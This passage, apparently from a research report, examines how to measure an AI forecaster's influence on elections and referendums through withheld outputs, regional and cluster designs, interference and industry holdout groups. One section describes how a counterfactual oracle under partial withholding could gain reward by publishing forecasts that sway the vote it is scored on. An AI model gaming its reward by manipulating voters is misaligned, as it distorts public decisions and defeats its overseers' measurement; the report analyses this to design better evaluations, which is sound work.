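Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works on *The Economist*'s forecasts, thinks these waits are too pessimistic because they are based only on who won. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he points out that a good model could predict not just that Ronald Reagan would win in 1984 but that he would get about 60% of the two-party vote. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) had explained that the vote share is informative in both landslides and near-ties, while the winner's name reveals little about a forecaster's skill in either, because anyone can call a landslide and calling a near-tie takes luck.

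Vote shares help a great deal when an AI is tested against a crude rule. Suppose the AI's predictions of the uninfluenced yes share typically miss by 3 points, while predicting the average of past votes typically misses by 6. If the rule's extra error is random, six erasures give the AI a 95% chance of having the smaller average squared error. At a 10% erasure rate, collecting six takes 20 years with three referendums a year and 240 years with a presidential election every four years.

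They help much less when both forecasters are competent. If the rival typically misses by 3.5 points instead of 6, the same calculation gives about 32 erasures, or 107 years of referendums. Gelman concedes that track records cannot rank reasonable forecasts. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's standing. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in 2008 and 2012, and the others were more accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the two methods had average errors of 0.9 and 1.0 points.

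Some decisions have no vote share. An assembly may instead deliver a list of recommendations, and the operator would have to decide in advance how to score a prediction of that list.

Another reply is to reject the 95% standard. The mathematician Daigle (2024), in *Election predictions can't be proven*, accepts that presidential forecasts cannot pass a significance test but notes that investors never wait for that much certainty. People can reasonably believe a forecaster on weaker evidence, such as a good record on other elections or a sound model. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, also argues that statistical methods can evaluate forecasts within a reasonable time, and that those that have held up over many elections are probably informative.

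Bayesian updating revises the odds after each result. Suppose an operator thinks it equally likely that an AI picks the right side 75% of the time or only 50%. Each correct call multiplies the odds in the AI's favor by 1.5, and each mistake halves them. After three correct calls and one mistake, the odds are about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. That might be enough to choose between two AI systems, though a significance test would be inconclusive. But if the AI is 75% accurate, it typically takes about 23 erasures to reach odds of 19 to 1, almost the same as the 24 elections in the table. Bayesian updating lets the operator act earlier by accepting more doubt, but it doesn't make the evidence accumulate any faster.

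Higher initial confidence in a forecaster would shorten the wait. Daigle suggests looking at the forecaster's record in congressional races, although Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success there carries over to presidential elections. If the forecaster is an AI that influences voters, most of its other forecasts were public too, so an impressive record might consist of predictions that came true because people saw them. An operator who started with high confidence because of that record would be assuming what the erasures are supposed to test.

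Gross errors in forecasts show up quickly. Gelman recalls in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (*Nature*, 2024) that some models gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016, while FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump 30% and *The New York Times* gave him 15%. Trump's victory was 30 times as likely under the 30% forecast as under a 1% forecast, but only twice as likely as under the 15% forecast. Gelman thinks it could take hundreds of years to tell reasonable forecasts apart.

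One erasure could likewise expose an AI that predicts 70% support for a proposal that gets 45%, but with one election every four years, the operator would wait 40 years on average for that erasure. If an AI reports 53% when the outcome without its influence would be 48%, the difference looks like an ordinary forecasting error, even though it is large enough to decide the tram vote.

### Can different decisions be pooled?

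The estimates of average outcomes and influence treat votes as repeated draws of one quantity, but real ballots put very different questions to voters. On 14 June 2026, the Swiss ballot paired an initiative against letting the population reach 10 million with a change to the law on civilian service, according to the FDFA's *Federal votes, popular initiatives* (2026). The yes share on one is little help in predicting the yes share on the other. Results also differ by the legal type of vote. Swissinfo reports that Swiss voters reject about 90% of popular initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot, and accept over 70% of mandatory referendums, which the constitution requires for any amendment.

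If an operator pools outcomes to predict how the tram vote would go without the AI, the tram vote has to resemble the others in the pool. An average over initiatives and mandatory referendums describes neither kind of vote, and a large sample would make that average more precise without correcting the error.

Pooling outcomes to estimate the average influence effect requires less. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average, however different the questions are, but any one small sample can still be badly misleading. If the operator withholds two forecasts from ten votes, five of each type, there is a 22% chance that both fall on initiatives. About 10% of initiatives pass, against 48% of the remaining eight votes, so the AI would seem to help proposals pass even if nobody paid attention to it. With hundreds of votes, the mix of types would be about the same with and without forecasts.

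Pooling prediction errors avoids much of this difficulty. If the AI predicts 30% for an initiative that gets 32%, and 65% for a mandatory referendum that gets 62%, the misses are 2 and 3 points. These misses can be compared even though the outcomes are 30 points apart, because each prediction already accounts for the type of vote. The operator only has to assume that the AI's misses on one kind of question are a fair guide to its misses on another. This assumption may fail if the AI has seen hundreds of votes on taxes and none on a new subject.

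Election researchers routinely pool errors in this way. *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting* tests variations of 19 models on 154 elections in 10 countries, and *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) pools races for president, senator and governor from 2004 to 2022. Gary King and colleagues tested a model on more than 10,000 congressional races, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers come up with a better way to forecast election results* (2023). Withholding the AI's output at random in 10% of 154 elections would yield about 15 erasures. If the AI's misses in those 15 were typically 3 points, its true typical miss could plausibly be from 2.2 to 4.6 points. With only three erasures, the range would be 1.7 to 11 points.

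A count of predictions can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. FiveThirtyEight checked its forecasts against hundreds of thousands of predictions, but Gelman and colleagues note that these included a new prediction for every race on every date. There were far fewer races, in only a few election years. Similarly, if an AI updates its forecast daily during a referendum campaign, all of its forecasts are scored against the same result.

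#### Votes decades apart

Collective decisions also differ over time. In *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025) fitted a model to each presidential election since 1952, relating votes to age, gender, race, income, education and type of area. They then used these models to predict later elections. Even with exact information about who would vote, the predictions were worse than always guessing a 50–50 split. Demographics changed too slowly to explain much, while groups changed how they voted and the parties changed their platforms.

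A 50–50 guess is unusually hard to beat in the United States because national elections there are close, but it would do badly on Swiss initiatives. However, Calvo and colleagues also found that voting patterns are more alike in consecutive elections than in elections further apart in time. With one erasure every 40 years, consecutive observations would come from electorates with different voters, parties and loyalties.

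The influence effect may also change. If an AI's influence grew steadily from zero to 8 points over 40 years, the average over that period would be 4 points, half the current effect. Pooled prediction errors have the same weakness because the AI changes too. An operator who replaced the model every year would go through 40 models, on average, for each presidential election with a withheld forecast, so the record would mostly describe systems that are no longer used.

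An operator can make a pool more uniform by narrowing it, but the pool will then contain fewer decisions. One option is to include only permanent assemblies, which meet repeatedly under the same rules. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of deliberative processes with a lasting legal or customary basis rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023. Most of them were local or regional. Another option is to pool by subject. Of the 148 assemblies that the OECD recorded in 2021–2023, 60 dealt with the environment, or 20 a year, which would give two erasures a year at a 10% rate. If 30% of those were national, as in the full set, a pool of national environmental assemblies would yield one erasure about every 20 months, usually in a different country.

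## Can withholding from some people or regions supply more samples?

A national election is a single decision, but millions of people vote in it and dozens of regions report their own results. If each region counted as a separate observation, one election in a country with 50 regions would provide as much data as 50 national elections, and most of the waiting times calculated so far would fall to a few years.

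Regions add little, however, when the question is how the whole country votes without the AI, because their votes tend to shift together. Good Morning America reported that all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., shifted to the right in 2024 compared with 2020. The last time all 51 shifted in the same direction was 1976, when they moved to the left. In each of the 11 elections in between, at least one did not move in the same direction as the others, so states also move partly independently.

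The intraclass correlation, ρ, describes how closely regions move together. A region's result can depart from its usual level because of a national swing that all regions share or a local deviation. If these departures have a standard deviation of σ, the national swing accounts for a fraction ρ of their variance and local deviations for the rest. The regions are unrelated when ρ = 0 and all move by the same amount when ρ = 1.

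Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an average over n regions and T elections:

σ²(1 − ρ)/(nT) + σ²ρ/T

The formula was used for the share of regional winners that a forecaster calls correctly, but the algebra also holds for yes shares. The first term shrinks as regions or elections are added, while the second shrinks only with more elections, because all the regions in one election share the same swing.

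With 50 regions, one election and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is σ² × (0.01 + 0.5), or 0.51σ². Two independent observations would give 0.5σ², so the 50 regions are about as informative as two independent observations. If σ is 6 points, averaging over all 50 lowers the typical error from 6 points to 4.3. With 5,000 regions, it would still be about 4.2.

Using smaller areas can reduce the number of independent observations. Grimmer and colleagues expect counties and precincts to be more strongly correlated than states, because the same polling error or campaign effort is likely to affect many of them. If 3,000 counties had a correlation of 0.6, they would be equivalent to 1.7 independent observations, fewer than the 50 states provide.

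The same limit applies to the AI's forecasting record. Suppose the operator withholds the AI's output from the whole country and then scores its predictions for 50 regions. If the AI has misjudged national opinion by 4 points, its predictions will miss in the same direction almost everywhere, so the 50 scores will mostly reflect the same error.

### Comparing regions within one election

The national swing does not affect the estimate if analysts compare regions in the same election. Suppose the operator picks 5 of the 50 regions at random, withholds the AI's output there and releases it in the other 45. The 5 regions average 48% yes and the other 45 average 53%. If the yes campaign had done 4 points better everywhere, the averages would have been 52% and 57%. The difference is 5 points either way, because subtracting one average from the other removes any shift that is the same in both groups.

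Only the local deviations are left. With m of n regions withheld, the variance of the difference is about

σ²(1 − ρ) × [1/m + 1/(n − m)]

For σ = 6, ρ = 0.5 and 5 of 50 regions, this variance is 18 × 0.222 = 4, so the standard error is 2 points. In the earlier table, reaching the same standard error took 100 whole votes at a 10% withholding rate, on the assumption that national results vary by 6 points. If they vary by only 4.3 points, as calculated above, about 51 votes would be enough, but these would still take 17 years at three referendums a year. The regional comparison takes one polling day. It also withholds less help, since a tenth of the regions go without the output once, while 51 votes at a 10% rate would leave the whole country without it about five times.

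The correlation that makes regions nearly useless for estimating the national level makes this comparison more precise:

| Correlation between regions (ρ) | Independent observations of the national level from 50 regions | Standard error of the influence effect, 5 of 50 regions withheld (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Analysts can also use the comparison to estimate how a vote would have gone without the AI's output, even if most people saw it. If nothing the AI produced reached the five withheld regions, and analysts have adjusted for each region's usual leaning, the 48% support in those regions is an estimate of what national support would have been without the AI. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the plausible range is roughly 44.5% to 51.5%. The AI probably changed the result, but the proposal might have passed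 anyway.

However, from one election we can measure the influence effect only for its own question, candidates and version of the AI. Suppose the true effect varies by 3 points from one election to the next. The comparison then estimates the long-run average effect with a standard error of 3.6 points instead of 2. Withholding from 25 regions instead of 5 would lower this only to 3.2, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between elections.

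The subtraction also removes any effect the AI has on all regions equally. Suppose its forecasts persuade a national party to drop an unpopular promise, which moves all 50 regions by 3 points, and reading the forecasts moves the supplied regions by another 2. The AI has moved the supplied regions by 5 points, but the estimate from the comparison is only 2. The other 3 points can't be distinguished from a national swing using the election results.

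### One person without AI and a whole electorate without it

Individual voters would supply far more observations than regions. If a million people voted and analysts could see every ballot, withholding the output from a random 10% would give a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Ballots are secret, so analysts would have to ask people how they voted. Even so, a survey of 10,000 people would give a standard error of 1.7 points, slightly better than the regional comparison.

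This precision is misleading because of interference, which occurs when one person's vote depends on what other people received. A voter who doesn't receive the AI's output still talks to friends who have read it, follows news written for people who have read it, and chooses between parties that campaign nationally. In a citizens' assembly, withholding the output from half the members would have little effect, because everyone deliberates together. Using separate assemblies on the same question would avoid this.

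*Minimax designs and estimators for causal inference under network interference* (2026) defines a direct effect and a total effect, which comparisons between individuals can confuse. The direct effect is the change when one person receives a treatment and their peers' treatment stays the same. The total effect is the difference between a treated person whose peers are all treated and an untreated person whose peers are all untreated. An electorate that wants to know what it would decide without the AI needs the total effect, but withholding AI output from scattered individuals gives something close to the direct effect.

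The debate over teenagers and social media involves the same confusion. Many experiments have found that people who quit for a few weeks feel only slightly better, and critics conclude that social media cannot explain much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, objects that the participants' friends kept using it. A teenager who quits alone may still see content that others pass on, be affected by their moods, miss out on a social life that has moved online, and live among institutions that have adapted to it. Most of these effects have counterparts in elections. Voters can forward an AI's forecast or repeat its arguments, and parties and newspapers can adapt to an electorate that consults it. Felton suggests randomizing whole groups to study widespread access to generative AI, among other things.

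The spillover can be much larger than the direct effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. Facebook and Twitter have acknowledged this limit in their own experiments.

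Analysts cannot calculate a collective effect by multiplying an estimate of the effect on individuals by a standard factor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that negative feedback can shrink a collective effect or even reverse it. For example, an AI's forecast of an easy win might bring out the losing side's supporters, whose votes could outweigh any gained from people who wanted to back the winner.

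#### Facebook ads in Mexico

An experiment in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections measured how much of an effect a comparison between neighbors can miss. For *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues worked with a nonpartisan group that bought Facebook ads reporting what share of a municipality's audited spending had been irregular. They divided each municipality into compact areas of roughly equal population, usually five, and randomly assigned municipalities to get ads in none of their areas, one in five, or four in five. The analysis covered 124 municipalities.

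The ads helped the party in office where the audit had found little or nothing wrong. The figures below compare the party's vote share in municipalities with ads to its share in municipalities without them.

| Share of areas targeted | Gain in targeted areas (points) | Gain in untargeted areas of the same municipality (points) | Difference between neighbors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
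| 80% | 7.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

An operator who withholds an AI's output from one neighborhood in five is in the situation shown in the bottom row. Comparing those neighborhoods with the others would give an influence of 0.1 points, even though the campaign had moved both groups by nearly 8 points. The effect was visible only in comparison with municipalities that had no ads.

Conversation seems to explain much of this. Only about 15% of adults in the targeted areas watched at least three seconds of an ad, far too few to account for the shift on their own. The effects were also larger in municipalities where more people were friends on Facebook. Enríquez and colleagues found no sign that politicians or the media had reacted, but the ads ran for only a week and stopped on the last day of campaigning. Parties would have much more time to adapt to an AI that voters had consulted for months.

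The experiment also shows why a small trial poorly predicts the results of a large one. Averaged over all areas, the gain was about 1.2 points at 20% targeting. Multiplying by four predicts 4.6 points at 80%, but the observed gain was 7.9. Each of the four estimates in the table has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so exactly how the gain changes with targeting is uncertain. The gains were still significantly larger at 80% than at 20%.

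#### What interference does to the AI's incentive

Interference also weakens the guarantee that a counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing people, because output withheld from only some people still reaches others who can affect the result. Suppose the operator rewards the AI for predicting the vote in the five regions that don't see its forecast, while the other 45 do. Without a forecast, the five regions would vote 48% yes. If the AI publishes a forecast of 53%, news of it raises their yes vote to 51%. The AI's reward then depends on a result it helped produce, so it can gain by publishing whatever makes the vote in those regions easier to predict.

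An operator can therefore use partial withholding to measure influence more often, while still rewarding the AI only when the whole country goes without its output.

### Ways to reduce interference

The operator can reduce interference by changing the unit of randomization, which is whatever the operator randomly assigns to have the output or not. If the operator assigns whole regions, most conversations take place between people in the same condition, but there are far fewer independent observations.

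Suppose a million voters live in 50 regions of 20,000. Two voters in the same region are barely more alike than two voters from different regions. An individual vote, counted as 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of about 50 points, while local deviations have one of 4.2 points, so the intraclass correlation between voters in a region is 18/2,500, or 0.0072. But assigning whole regions multiplies the variance by

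1 + (20,000 − 1) × 0.0072 = 145

The million voters are then worth about 6,900 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.17 points to 2.

*Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) finds that merging people into fewer clusters lowers the bias of the estimate and raises its variance. Suppose the AI's true influence is 5 points. If an operator withholds output from 50 of 500 towns, the standard error is 0.6 points, but so much influence crosses town borders that the average estimate is 3. If the operator withholds it from 5 of 50 regions instead, the standard error is 2 points and the average estimate is 4.5. In a single election, both designs have a typical total error of about 2.1 points. When estimates are averaged over four elections with the same influence, the regional design's error falls to 1.1 points but the town design's falls only to 2.0,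 because averaging reduces chance error but not bias.

The best cluster size depends on how far effects spread between areas. *Balancing Interference and Correlation in Spatial Experimental Designs* (2025) proves that, without this interference, randomizing the smallest units gives the least error as long as no two areas are negatively correlated. Strong interference favors large clusters, and the best design usually lies between the extremes. In one of the paper's examples, the best design had three clusters.

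A region that goes without the AI for a whole campaign still differs from one that never had it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this kind of experiment to asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would keep nearly all their fluency, and it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Voters may likewise keep opinions they formed with the AI's help in earlier years.

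#### Clusters of friends

Regional borders only roughly match who talks to whom. An alternative is to map a social network, divide it into clusters of closely connected people, and withhold the output from entire clusters. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, traces this approach to work by Ugander and colleagues.

Withholding output from whole clusters leaves many more people without it along with all their contacts. If the operator withholds from individuals at a 10% rate, the chance that a person and all 100 of that person's contacts go without the output is 1 in 10¹⁰¹. If it withholds from clusters at the same rate, the chance is 1 in 10 when the person and contacts all belong to one cluster, and 1 in 1,000 when they are spread over three. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) states more generally that clustering solves the problem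 only when the clusters match the real network.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a test of the idea at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where sharing between users makes ordinary experiments underestimate effects. The platform ran two experiments in parallel, one randomizing individual users and the other clusters, and checked how much sharing stayed within each group.

Elections are a harder case because officials count votes by place, not by circle of friends. The operator would need surveys, or could study only turnout, and only where voter records are public. Friends also tend to resemble each other, and *Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (2026) warns that clusters of similar people can leave the two groups unrepresentative. If the few withheld clusters happened to be mostly students, the comparison would partly measure how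 students vote.

#### Buffer zones

The operator can also withhold the output from a whole region but count only the votes cast well inside it, leaving a buffer zone along the border. In a square region 50 kilometers across, a buffer 5 kilometers wide covers 36% of the area, and one 10 kilometers wide covers 64%. If people are spread evenly, the same share of them go without the AI's help and contribute no data. The estimate loses little precision, because most of the chance error comes from differences between regions and not from the number of voters in each. However, people in the interior may vote differently from those near the border.

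The Mexican experiment offers some evidence that narrow buffers could be enough. Enríquez and colleagues looked at 640 precincts in other municipalities within 5 kilometers of an experimental area and found no sign that the ads had affected votes there. They used only about 30% of the experimental areas for this check, so they could have missed a modest spillover. Buffers also don't block influence that travels through national news, online friendships or party platforms.

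#### Varying the withheld share

A two-stage design, also known as a randomized saturation design, measures the interference. The operator first assigns each region a share of people to supply, then randomly picks which people or neighborhoods to supply. The Mexican study used this design, with shares of 0%, 20% and 80%. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) points out that the simpler designs are special cases. The operator randomizes whole regions if every share is 0% or 100%, and only within regions if every region has the same share.

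To detect spillovers, analysts take people without the output and compare those in regions where few others have it with those in regions where most others do. If nobody is affected by what others received, the two groups should differ only by chance. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, develop exact tests of this hypothesis, and of the weaker one that no person's spillover exceeds a chosen limit. An operator could use such a test to find out whether a comparison within regions is safe. In Mexico, the relevant gains were 0.9 and 7.8 points, so a comparison within regions was not safe there.

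Saturation designs provide extra information, but *Causal clustering* (2023) shows that they give more biased estimates of the total effect than designs that treat whole clusters alike. It recommends the latter to researchers whose main concern is bias. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) finds that saturation designs can also lose efficiency when there are no spillovers. With only five regions, testing several withholding shares would leave only one or two regions at each.

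None of these designs measures influence that reaches the whole country through shared institutions. To measure that influence, the operator has to withhold the output from everyone, so the unit of randomization is again the entire election.

### Too few withheld regions

Withholding the output from one large region may deprive a million people of it, but produces only one withheld observation. If a local scandal or a popular candidate moved that region's vote by 5 points, analysts could not distinguish that shift from the effect of the AI's absence.

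As with whole votes, ordinary software understates the error when AI output is withheld from very few regions. Alvarez and colleagues show that standard errors "clustered" by region, the usual correction for correlated voters, do not solve this, and advise against reporting such errors when only one cluster is treated.

The 2-point standard error for five withheld regions is therefore correct only if σ and ρ are known or if analysts can estimate the local variation from all 50 regions. If analysts do not assume that withheld and supplied regions vary equally, they must estimate the variation mostly from the five withheld regions, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 5.6 points to about 7.

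Another approach assumes only that each withheld region's error is as likely to be positive as negative. Analysts subtract the supplied regions' average from each withheld region's result. If the AI has no influence, flipping the sign of any of these differences should produce an equally likely set of results. With K withheld regions there are 2^K patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^K, which is 0.06 for five regions and 0.03 for six. At the usual 5% threshold, the test therefore needs at least six withheld regions to detect any influence, however large.

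With a single withheld region, analysts have to make an assumption about how noisy it is. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) describes an earlier test by Hagemann that requires a limit on this noise. If the withheld region's standard deviation is at most twice that of all but one of the other regions, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level needs at least 14 other regions. Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting how noisy the withheld region would have to be for the finding to disappear. The finding is weak if the region would only have to be slightly noisier than the others.

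Randomization inference avoids these assumptions, and with 5 of 50 regions there are more than two million possible selections, so the number of selections no longer limits the p-value. With one region, the minimum p-value is 1 in 50, or 0.02, but a single region always differs from many of the others in some way. If it is a city and only 10 of the 50 regions are cities, a skeptic can fairly ask how it compares with the other nine cities. Alvarez and colleagues favor restricting the test to selections with the same imbalance when the imbalance is likely to distort the result, which here leaves 10 selections and a minimum p-value of 0.1.

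Many countries also have fewer than 50 regions. Switzerland has 26 cantons, so a 10% rate would withhold the output from about three of them on a given voting day. With the same σ and ρ as before, the standard error would be 2.6 points and the minimum detectable effect at least 7.3 points. The sign-flipping test would need six cantons, or a rate of 23%. The operator could instead draw three new cantons on each of two voting days and reach six in about a year. This would require that people in the selected cantons not get the information from another AI system or from someone in another canton.

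## What have long-term holdout groups in industry shown?

Internet companies have long run similar comparisons, with individual users instead of cantons. A company withholds a feature from a random share of users, called a holdout group, often for years, while everyone else has it. Some of these groups contain millions of people, so they show what a long-running comparison can achieve with many observations.

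### How a holdout works

Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of newsfeed ads since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, describes how Facebook assigns users to this group. It applies a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input into a number that looks random, to the ID number each person receives on joining. Facebook could, for example, sort the results into 1,000 equal bins and hold out everyone in five of them. The same ID always gives the same result, so people stay in one group for as long as they use Facebook. New users keep joining both groups, which prevents the comparison from gradually becoming limited to long-time users.

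Pandora, an internet radio service, also mixes a code unique to the experiment into the hash, according to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Without such a code, the same people could land in the control group of every test.

A company can withhold one feature from a group of users or withhold everything it launches. If it withholds everything, it also has to choose a comparison group. GrowthBook, which makes software for experiments, describes two options for a company with a 5% holdout. The company can compare the holdout with another 5% of users who receive only the features that passed testing, or with 5% who also went through the failed experiments. The first comparison measures the effect of the finished product, and the second measures the effect of what most users experienced. The operator of an AI would face the same choice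 if voters had used several versions of it, including some that the operator later withdrew.

Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* gives 1% to 5% of users as the common size for a holdout. A larger group would give more precise estimates, but it would also deprive more people of a feature that has already tested well. With ten million users, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people, which by the earlier formula is enough to detect a change of 0.44 percentage points in a share near 50%, such as the share of users who return each week. With a 5% holdout, the smallest detectable change would be 0.2 points.

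Large holdouts also affect the people outside them. Some features work only between two people, and *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) assumes that a pair cannot use such a feature if either person is in the holdout. With a 5% holdout, everyone else would then lose the feature on about 5% of their connections.

### Delayed effects

Companies keep long-term holdout groups because most of their tests are too short to measure the outcomes they care about most, such as whether people still use the service the next year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months.

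A short test would have underestimated how strongly advertising affects Pandora's listeners. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora gave nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, different amounts of advertising, and kept another 10% on the usual amount. Almost 35 million people took part. After 21 months, listeners' sensitivity to the number of ads was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize.

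Other effects shrink over time or even change direction, as in these cases from Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranks posts with fewer checks on quality | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
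| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

The experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time and that published work exaggerates how often they do because such cases make interesting reading. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust. Few companies run tests long enough to settle the question, and those that do tend to choose their most important features for these tests.

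A trial of an AI that advises voters, run in the last weeks of one campaign, would resemble the short tests. It could not show whether voters would rely on the AI more as they got used to it or learn to discount it.

### Cumulative effects

The effects of many small changes are also hard to add up. Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluation* warns that ten features that each raised a metric by 1% in testing may not raise it by 10% together, because they can interact or take users from one another.

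The sum also tends to be too high because companies launch the features that did well in tests, and some did well by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a company tests 100 features that each raise usage by 0.2%. Each test has a standard error of 0.2%, and the company launches a feature only if its estimated gain exceeds 0.4%. About 16 will pass, with an average estimate of 0.5%. Their estimates add up to 8%, but if the features don't interact, usage has risen by only about 3%. A holdout that received none of the 16 would give an estimate of the true total without this bias.

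In *Winner's Curse* (2018), Lee and Shen addressed this problem at Airbnb by estimating the bias in the total effect of launched features. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) adds that the bias persists no matter how many experiments a company runs, as long as each has a limited sample. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which pulls noisy estimates toward the average of all the tests. In the example, it would pull the winners toward 0.2%. Such a correction depends on having the right model. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves that its version removes the bias when the company's prior beliefs about its features are correct. A holdout doesn't require such beliefs, but it cannot show which features produced the gain.

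A developer who tests an AI for influence over voters could make the opposite mistake. Suppose each of ten updates moves the yes share by 0.5 points, and each update's test can reliably detect only shifts of 2 points or more. About nine of the updates will pass as harmless, and together they will move the yes share by 4.5 points, enough to approve the tram line. The developer would have to compare voters who received all the updates with voters who received none to find the total effect.

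*Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes a holdout at LinkedIn that kept 2% of members out of a whole set of experiments. The holdout showed that the changes together increased job views and page views, but had the side effect of moving LinkedIn further from equal representation of men and women on its metrics. The imbalance had faded about two months later, perhaps because LinkedIn had made more changes.

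### Facebook without ads

By 2022, some people in Facebook's holdout had gone nine years without an ad in their newsfeed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. They offered each participant, across 13 countries, one randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. Participants knew that some of those who accepted would be paid.

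The sample had 53,083 people, about a quarter of them from the group without ads. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 a month to give up Facebook, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads on Facebook's value to users runs from a loss of $3.06 a month (almost 10%) to a gain of $1.25 (about 4%).

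The minimum detectable effect was $3.18, also about 10% of the value. If ads really lowered the value by 5%, a study of this size would have had about a 29% chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a 1% loss would take about 100 times as many respondents, or more than five million.

The bottleneck was the survey rather than the size of the holdout. Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in slides also titled *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, put Facebook's user base at over three billion, so a 0.5% holdout is about 15 million people. But Facebook sent 9.6 million survey invitations to get 53,083 answers, and each answer showed only whether one person's price was above or below one sum. Time spent on Facebook, which the company records automatically, was clearly lower, by 9.4%, for people with ads.

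Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of their ads raised their time on the platform by 6%. In the holdout, people without ads spent about 10% more time than people with them. An effect that grows over the years could explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in who took part and how many ads remained.

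A survey about votes could be more precise than the survey about prices. If the same number of people in each group reported how they had voted in a close referendum, analysts could detect a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, before any adjustment for who chose to respond. That adjustment could matter because response rates can differ between groups. In the Facebook survey, 3.1% of people without ads responded after seeing the invitation and completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of people with ads. Weighting the answers to correct for differences in who responded did not change the main result.

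The harder problem is that a holdout of individual voters, however large, would measure only the effect of one person losing the AI while everyone around them still uses it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result has the same limitation. They call it partial equilibrium because it describes one person who stops receiving ads while everyone else still gets them. If Facebook removed ads for everybody, companies might sell different products at different prices, and the posts on Facebook might change too.

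### Twitter without ranking

Twitter's holdout is more relevant to politics. Until 2016, the home timeline showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Twitter then introduced an algorithm that ranked posts by predicted relevance and added some from other accounts, but kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old timeline. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of the other users.

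The researchers measured how much the ranked timeline increased the reach of politicians' posts. If a party's posts reached 10% of users with the old timeline and 20% of those with the ranked one, the amplification was 100%. They tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

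Some individual politicians gained as much as 400% in reach while others lost reach, and party membership did not predict who gained. The individual and party results can differ because politicians in the same party may reach many of the same people. A party's audience grows more when ten of its politicians each gain different readers than when all ten gain the same ones.

Although the experiment included millions of users, the researchers do not regard their figures as unbiased estimates of the algorithm's effect. People with the old timeline still saw posts that users with the ranked timeline had shared. The researchers expect this interference to have shrunk the differences between the groups, so the true amplification was probably larger. Users in the ranked group could also switch the ranking off.

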